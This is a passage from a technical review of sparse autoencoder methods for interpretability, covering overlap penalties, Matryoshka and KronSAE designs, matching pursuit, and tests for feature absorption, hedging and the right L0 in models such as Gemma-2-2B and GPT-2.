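| BatchTopK with overlap penalty | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

Composition here is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a second, smaller sparse autoencoder can explain. The penalty more than halved absorption with almost no loss in reconstruction, though Matryoshka training nearly eliminated absorption. Some absorption may remain because the penalty is squared and averaged over all latents, so it puts little pressure on any one pair of latents.

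Training directly minimised the cosines in the third column, so their low values are not evidence of better features. The composition score is only slightly more independent of the training objective, because directions that are far apart are harder to build from a few shared parts. *C²R* (2026), which adds a penalty for consistency across samples, reports slightly better composition than the overlap penalty, but it has the same weakness because it measures composition by the cosine with the nearest latent. The drop in absorption is stronger evidence because the absorption score depends on which latents fire. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the penalised autoencoder was better at separating a profession from a gender that always accompanied it in the data, which is stronger evidence too.

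Later penalties differ in what they count as overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of decoder columns. With more latents than dimensions and columns of length 1, this sum has a minimum above zero, and very different dictionaries can reach it. For example, a dictionary that contains every axis of the space twice scores as well as one whose latents are spread out evenly. Penalising only each column's overlap with its nearest neighbour, as Korznikov and colleagues do, would penalise the duplicates.

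*MetaSAEs* penalizes latents that can be reconstructed from a few other directions, which can detect blends that pairwise scores miss. For example, a latent that mixes nine perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with each, but nine latents, one for each feature, can reconstruct it exactly.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders change the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full width and add up the errors of all the reconstructions that use only the first mᵢ latents:

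loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + …

In versions with an L1 penalty, each level also has its own penalty. The table shows this loss applied to the nested pair, where the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. The inner level contains only the parent's latent, and the last row uses λ = 0.1.

| | Planted solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|
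| Squared error, parent's latent only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation, parent's latent only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Total activation, both latents | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.105 | 0.147 |

If the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present, the inner level reconstructs nothing on those inputs. The absorbed solution therefore has a higher loss than the unabsorbed one at any λ below about 0.6, whereas with the ordinary loss it has a lower loss at every λ.

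Bussmann and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with a Matryoshka autoencoder on a tree of 20 planted features in 20 dimensions. They used 20 latents, drew ten prefix sizes at random for each batch, and adjusted the penalty until the L0 matched the planted average of 1.23. The ordinary autoencoder absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents active whichever child was present, and its directions matched the planted ones with only small traces of other features. This is direct evidence that the Matryoshka loss prevents absorption, but the experimenters supplied the correct width and L0. The tree was also very sparse, which should keep hedging low.

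On Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka autoencoder with five fixed levels from 2,048 to 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had an absorption score of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed only one latent to identify a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three on average. It also did better in tests that removed one concept and checked whether others survived. However, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method doesn't guarantee that different training runs or sparsity levels produce the same useful features.

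### Why the inner levels hedge

Each inner level of a Matryoshka autoencoder is a narrow autoencoder without latents for the child features, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging, so a test for absorption alone would show only the improvement.

Their remedy is to multiply the loss of each inner level by a weight β. A weight of 1 gives the usual Matryoshka loss and 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder. They demonstrate it on four perpendicular features. The parent fires on 25% of inputs, and each of three children fires on 15% of the parent's inputs and never without it. There are four latents, and the inner level contains only the first. Training starts from the planted solution and runs for 100 million inputs, so any mixing shows where the loss pulls the weights:

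- At β = 0, the parent's encoder gains a negative amount of every child, which is absorption.
- When the outer loss has no influence on the parent's latent, which corresponds to an infinite β, the encoder gains a positive amount of every child, which is hedging.
- At β = 0.25, the two roughly cancel and the autoencoder is nearly perfect.

A rough calculation shows how they cancel. Suppose a child is present on a fraction q of the parent's inputs. Including a share h of the child in the parent's decoder reduces the inner error, but when the child is absent the outer reconstruction contains h too much of it, and no latent can subtract it. The two errors balance at

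h = βq / (β + 1 − q)

For q = 0.15, this gives 0.15 at infinite β, 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 0.25. The encoder tends to follow the decoder, but the L1 penalty lowers its share of the child:

encoder share ≈ h − λ(1 + β) / (2β)

The correct β makes these two terms equal, so it depends on λ as well as the data. Even with this β, the decoder keeps a little of each child, about 3% here.

The calculation also explains why Chanin and colleagues could not fully balance hedging and absorption when the three children had different rates. With rates of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, β = 0.17 worked best, but the most common child still showed slight hedging and the rarest slight absorption. In the formula, h is 0.003, 0.035 and 0.13 for the three children, while the amount subtracted is the same for all of them, so no single β can cancel h for all three. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight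 for each latent but leave this to future work.

In Gemma-2-2B, they trained BatchTopK autoencoders with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each level inside it had the weight of the next one out times a fixed multiplier. They trained ten random seeds for each multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, beat both the ordinary and the usual Matryoshka autoencoder at three things:

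- isolating individual concepts;
- finding a concept with one latent;
- avoiding feature splitting.

Absorption remained low. A second test of concept removal kept improving at higher multipliers, although it should measure the same thing as the first. Chanin and colleagues say they do not fully understand the discrepancy.

With ten seeds, the gains are unlikely to be noise. But they don't show that hedging and absorption cancelled in Gemma as they did in the toy model, because nobody knows which latents the autoencoder should have learned. The toy experiment started training at the planted solution, so it shows only that this solution stays nearly in place at the right β, not that an autoencoder would find it from a random start.

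### Pairing latents in the encoder

Kurochkin and colleagues build co-occurrence into the encoder. Their design, KronSAE, divides the latents into groups called heads. Each head computes two short lists of preliminary activations, u and v, and has one latent for every pair of entries:

latent (i, j) = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both are positive, otherwise 0

Four heads, each with lists of 2 and 32 entries, produce 256 latents from 136 preliminary activations, which reduces the encoder's computation. A TopK rule then keeps the largest latents, and each latent has its own decoder column.

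They tested the design on their planted blocks of correlated features. The small network's own directions had scored 0.59 for matching the planted pattern, while TopK scored 0.12 and four versions of KronSAE scored between 0.17 and 0.30. The planted pattern was concentrated in about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 46 for the best KronSAE and 59 for TopK.

KronSAE did better than TopK at reproducing groups of related features, though it was still far from the planted pattern. The test favours a design with groups, and Kurochkin and colleagues say they expected the design to suit the data. The test doesn't show that any single planted feature got its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, the KronSAE versions tended to have less absorption than TopK, with a similar amount of splitting.

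The design may encourage latents that combine features. If uᵢ detects red and vⱼ detects squares, the latent for the pair represents "red square", and neither red nor square has its own decoder column unless another latent supplies one. Kurochkin and colleagues found that the preliminary activations were harder to interpret than the latents and often had several unrelated meanings, so a user couldn't simply read parent features such as red and square from them.

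*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a design with two levels of latents, one for general concepts and one for specific ones. One of its penalties is meant to avoid duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", by requiring the encoder row of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder columns of all the others. This penalty wouldn't prevent absorption between two top-level latents, because in the absorbed solution the parent's encoder, f₁ − f₂, is perpendicular to the child's decoder, (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

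### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once, so no latent's value can depend on what the others have already explained. Matching pursuit instead chooses latents one at a time. At each step it takes the decoder column that has the largest dot product with the residual, the part of the input not yet explained, and subtracts that column, scaled by the dot product, from the residual.

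After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the column just used. A child's latent can therefore represent what remains after its parent's latent has fired, without having to include the parent's direction.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested the matching pursuit encoder on a planted tree of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. They varied how much the directions of features on the same level overlapped and reported the median of ten runs. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children but preserved the overlaps within a level. Matryoshka autoencoders kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. When the overlap was low or moderate, matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the overlaps within them. When the overlap was high, it recovered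 both less well, and eventually it preserved the separation at the expense of the overlaps.

Hedging would explain the Matryoshka result. If the parent's latent contains a little of every child, it wrongly adds some of the absent siblings when only one child is present. That child's latent can correct the error by including a negative amount of its siblings.

The design of matching pursuit doesn't guarantee that it avoids absorption, though. Given the input f₁ + f₂ and a dictionary containing f₁ and the joint direction, it picks the joint direction first and finishes in one step. If the features have fixed strengths, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs every input from a nested pair as well as the planted one does, and it needs fewer steps when both features are active. If the strengths vary independently, the joint direction leaves an error that the planted dictionary avoids, as long as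 the encoder is allowed two steps. The planted test is therefore only evidence about what training finds.

On four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs at the same L0. Its decoder columns overlapped more than theirs overall, but the columns it used together on one input overlapped less. It would therefore do worse on an overlap score computed over the whole dictionary, even though the planted test suggests that such dictionaries can be more accurate.

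Costa and colleagues didn't propose the method as a better autoencoder in general. They note that choosing columns one at a time isn't guaranteed to give the best set, and that the method may work poorly on data without a hierarchy. On *SynthSAEBench*, where most planted features have no latent, it reconstructed the data accurately but learned poor directions.

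## How can these faults be detected in language models, where nothing is planted?

Planted data can show that a fault is possible and what causes it, but not that it occurs in a language model. To test for the fault there, researchers need a prediction that would fail if the fault were absent and that they can check without knowing the model's features. For example, they can't directly check whether a latent mixes two of the model's features, but they can compare dictionaries of different widths to see whether the latent's direction changes as expected when the dictionary gets wider.

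### Adding latents and watching the old ones move

If a feature that a dictionary lacks later gets a latent of its own, the latents that hedged by taking in part of it no longer need their share and should give it up. Chanin and colleagues turn this into a score called the hedging degree:

1. Train an autoencoder on 250 million tokens of text.
2. Copy it and add 64 latents with random directions to the copy.
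3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder columns in the two versions.
5. Measure how much of that difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder columns.
6. Subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

Training the unextended version further matters because decoder columns would drift even if nobody added a latent.

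The nested pair from the one-latent experiment gives a rough idea of the score's size. The latent there was f₁ plus a quarter of f₂, or 0.97f₁ + 0.24f₂ at length 1. If a new latent along f₂ lets it return to f₁, it loses 0.24 along the new direction. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of any change, or 0.04 here, so this latent would score about 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. If the new latent absorbs the parent, its column is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the score falls to about 0.11, so absorption can hide some of the hedging.

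Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The hedging degree was far higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at the largest width. BatchTopK autoencoders had a higher hedging degree than L1 autoencoders, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages some mixing of positively correlated features. The choice of layer made little difference.

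L0 also had little effect on the hedging degree. Between about 5 and 200, only very low values seemed to raise it, and only for BatchTopK. The hedging degree detects only mixing that extra width removes, so it would miss the damage in the toy models in which a low L0 ruined every latent. Adding latents does not raise the limit on how many can fire, so it would not undo mixing that the limit causes.

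The score may fall with width partly because the same number of new latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half and a dictionary of 65,536 by a tenth of a percent. If each new latent disturbed a fixed number of old ones, the average would fall 512-fold over this range, even if the disturbed latents were equally impure at every width. The score also covers only the features that the new latents learn, and a wide dictionary could contain traces of thousands of others. At a width of 8,192, the score kept rising until Chanin and colleagues had added about 250 latents.

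Random directions are also a lenient baseline. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both training noise and new latents probably follow the high-variance directions. Old columns could then drift along the new ones more than along random ones, even without hedging. The small score at 65,536 latents is therefore weak evidence of hedging, but the large scores at narrow widths are harder to explain without it. Chanin and colleagues did not compute the hedging degree on planted data, where they could have compared it with the true amount of mixing.

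They also added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents, trained on the same layer, and continued training. The new latent fired on links to CSS files (which set the style of a web page) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly appears in links to CSS files. Since "rel" can also introduce other kinds of file, they interpreted the old latent as the parent and the new one as its child.

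Hedging predicts this kind of pair, and the procedure did not favour related latents over unrelated ones. But this is a single case, and the parent–child reading is based on the texts where the two latents fire most strongly. A different structure could produce the same movement. If the model represented links as a continuous range of cases, the "rel" latent would point to the middle of the range, and a new latent that took over one end would push it towards the other. A positive result therefore shows that the old latent's direction depended on the new latent's absence, but not that either latent now matches a feature of the model.

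### Finding L0 from the decoder

Even a wide dictionary mixes features if L0 is wrong, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the decoder to find the right L0. Most features are absent from any one input, so the decoder column of a clean latent should usually have a dot product near zero with the input. A column with traces of many features will have a nonzero dot product with the input when any of those features are present.

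The score is computed on a batch of b inputs by subtracting the decoder bias from each input and taking the dot product of the result with every decoder column. These projections are sorted from largest to smallest, and the score is the one at position n × b, roughly the nth largest projection on a typical input. The value of n is set well above any plausible L0 but no higher than about half the SAE's width, so the score should come from latents that ought to be inactive. A lower score should mean cleaner latents.

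The test on the toy model with 50 correlated features used five autoencoders trained at each L0 from 2 to 25. For both n = 12 and n = 18, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the stated true value, and nearly flat just above 11. If the true L0 is instead 9.9, as the listed firing rates imply, the minimum is slightly too high, which the flat stretch could explain. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine between decoder columns, was also lowest at 11.

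For language models, they compared the score with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents predict a labelled property of a text. All the autoencoders had 32,768 latents.

| Model and layer | Decoder-projection score (n = 16,000) | Peak of sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7, BatchTopK | Clear minimum near an L0 of 200 | About 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5, BatchTopK | Steep rise below about 200; long shallow stretch above, which contains the minimum | About 200 |
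| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | Minimum at 200–250 | Near the minimum |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | Minimum at 200–250, with little rise above it | Near the minimum, with a mild decline above it |

Because the minimum is sometimes shallow or misplaced, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend looking for the elbow, the point just before the score starts to climb steeply as L0 decreases. The score was high at low L0 in every sweep, so the test is better at detecting when L0 is too low than when it is too high.

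The choice of n changes what the score measures. In the toy model, about a quarter of all projections lie above the score at n = 12, so the score reflects how widely they spread. In the language models, n = 16,000 is almost half of 32,768. If the projections formed a symmetric bell curve around zero, the score would lie only 0.03 standard deviations above zero. A slight shift of the whole curve could then move the score as much as a large change in spread. Setting n to 16,000 gave the clearest minima, but the argument about clean latents doesn't explain why.

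Histograms, which show the spread of the projections directly, partly support the argument. In layer 12, the histogram was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but it had a hump of large projections to one side. The hump is one reason Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that no single L0 suits every latent.

The agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence that the elbow is meaningful, since probing uses labels that are not used to compute the score. But probing could peak at an intermediate L0 without any mixing, because raising L0 trades missed cases for false alarms. The decoder could also project more strongly on typical inputs at low L0 because the few active latents must cover the most common and variable directions, which may be real features. Neither toy sweep included nested features, so a low score is not evidence that a dictionary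 is free of absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100, and concluded that most are too sparse. That conclusion goes beyond their measurements, because the right L0 depends on width, and they measured it at only one width, in three layers of two small models. Their method also needs a series of trained autoencoders. An optimiser that adjusted L0 during training worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

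### Checking GPT-2 for latents that an optimum forbids

The convex-hull condition implies that no latent in an optimal L1 dictionary fires only when another does. Dorrell checked this on an existing autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. The test used 65,024 tokens and the 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of them. None of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Dorrell also found no violations among 77 million pairs when including rarer latents, or among the sets of up to 100 latents tested.

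A pair passes easily, however, because the child only has to fire strongly enough on a single token where the parent doesn't fire. If the columns are perpendicular and the child fires on 0.5% of tokens, about 1/200 of its usual strength is enough. The result therefore doesn't rule out pairs that are nested 99% of the time. Absorbed pairs also pass. English text surely contains many nested concepts, so the absence of nested latents fits the theory that the loss removes them, and is not evidence that the dictionary matches the model's features.

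Dorrell then ran the autoencoder on data from other layers, where it should no longer be optimal. The table also includes the related test for missing features. Its ratio is the weakest penalty at which an optimal autoencoder could leave out what this one leaves out, divided by the penalty used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation.

| Layer of GPT-2 | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs | Missing-feature ratio |
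|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 | 0.19–0.35 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 | 17 |

The violations show that the pairwise test can fail, so the clean result at layer 8 was not guaranteed. But the test is insensitive, and reconstruction error gives an earlier warning. The test found no violations at layers 7 and 9, where the unexplained variance had roughly doubled, and only three violating pairs at layer 10, where the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation.

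Changing the text had a similar effect. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. A latent for foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", fired across French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" did. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent that detects islands and beaches on English web pages was. In an autoencoder with only 768 latents, the missing-feature ratio stayed below 1 on all the Wikipedia data and reached 1.9 on code.

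Dorrell looked for these hierarchies in the training text and didn't find them. In English, the "as" or "like" latent almost always fires without the foreign-word latent. The hierarchy appears because one latent fires nearly everywhere on unfamiliar data. A violation is therefore a useful warning that the dictionary no longer fits the data, but it doesn't show that the model itself treats one concept as a special case of the other.

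The missing-feature test is also of little use for detecting hedging. On the training text, the ratio was below 1 at every width, even 768, although narrow dictionaries should hedge most. A dictionary can still pass if it has already mixed the missing features into its latents.

### Latents that fire together

In December 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recorded which latents fire on the same tokens in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed the links between the least similar pairs until the largest group of linked latents had at most 200 members. Most latents ended up alone, and the rest formed clusters. Many of the clusters had an obvious meaning, such as months of the year.

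One cluster in GPT-2 has five latents that fire on the characters after the slash in social media links. No single latent identifies a character's position, but their activations together distinguish the first character from the third or the fifth. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One latent fires in every case, and others fire specifically on "one of", "some of" or "all of". The relative activation of the "some of" and "all of" latents shifts gradually across phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of".

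Clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew, and Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, thinks feature splitting is the likely reason. But even in large autoencoders, latents fired together more often than expected by chance.

Results from the toy models suggest that a cluster is not reliable evidence either that the model has a group of related features or that the autoencoder has failed. In the experiment with colours and shapes, the planted dictionary fires a colour latent and a shape latent on every input, and each such pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The composed dictionary, with one latent for each combination, fires only one latent per input when the two strengths are equal, so only the planted dictionary would form a cluster. Absorption also reduces clustering, because a parent's latent that switches off for its child never fires alongside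 the child's latent. Fewer clusters in wider dictionaries could therefore mean cleaner latents or more absorption.

A wrong dictionary can also create a cluster. For the two planted features that each fire on 10% of inputs and together on 5%, the correct latents have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The similarity rises to 0.67 in the degenerate dictionary that a high L0 allows, where the second latent also fires whenever f₁ is present. In Gemma-2-2B, the cluster for "of" had more distinct categories at an L0 of 22 than at about 80. The lower L0 may have removed spurious firings or forced the autoencoder to merge features that belong together.

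The method can also miss real relationships. If a child feature fires on 1% of tokens, always with a parent that fires on 10%, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, so the pruning may cut the link. In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues also ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise, which may discard the weak firings that remain after partial absorption.

In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a forum post about co-occurring features in toy models, Clarke described a case that looks more like a fault. Latents for days of the week occur with a parent latent that shows whether the token begins with a space. When a day's latent and the parent are both active, each activates at roughly half strength. Latents for unrelated, perpendicular features would not weaken each other, so the decoder columns of the day and parent latents probably share a direction. But the halving doesn't show which of the two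 columns, if either, is wrong.

For days of the week, both latents and their mixtures may be the wrong units of analysis. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models arrange the days in a circle, a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can represent. Several latents could fire together because each covers part of the circle, and separating them would not bring any of them closer to the representation the model uses.
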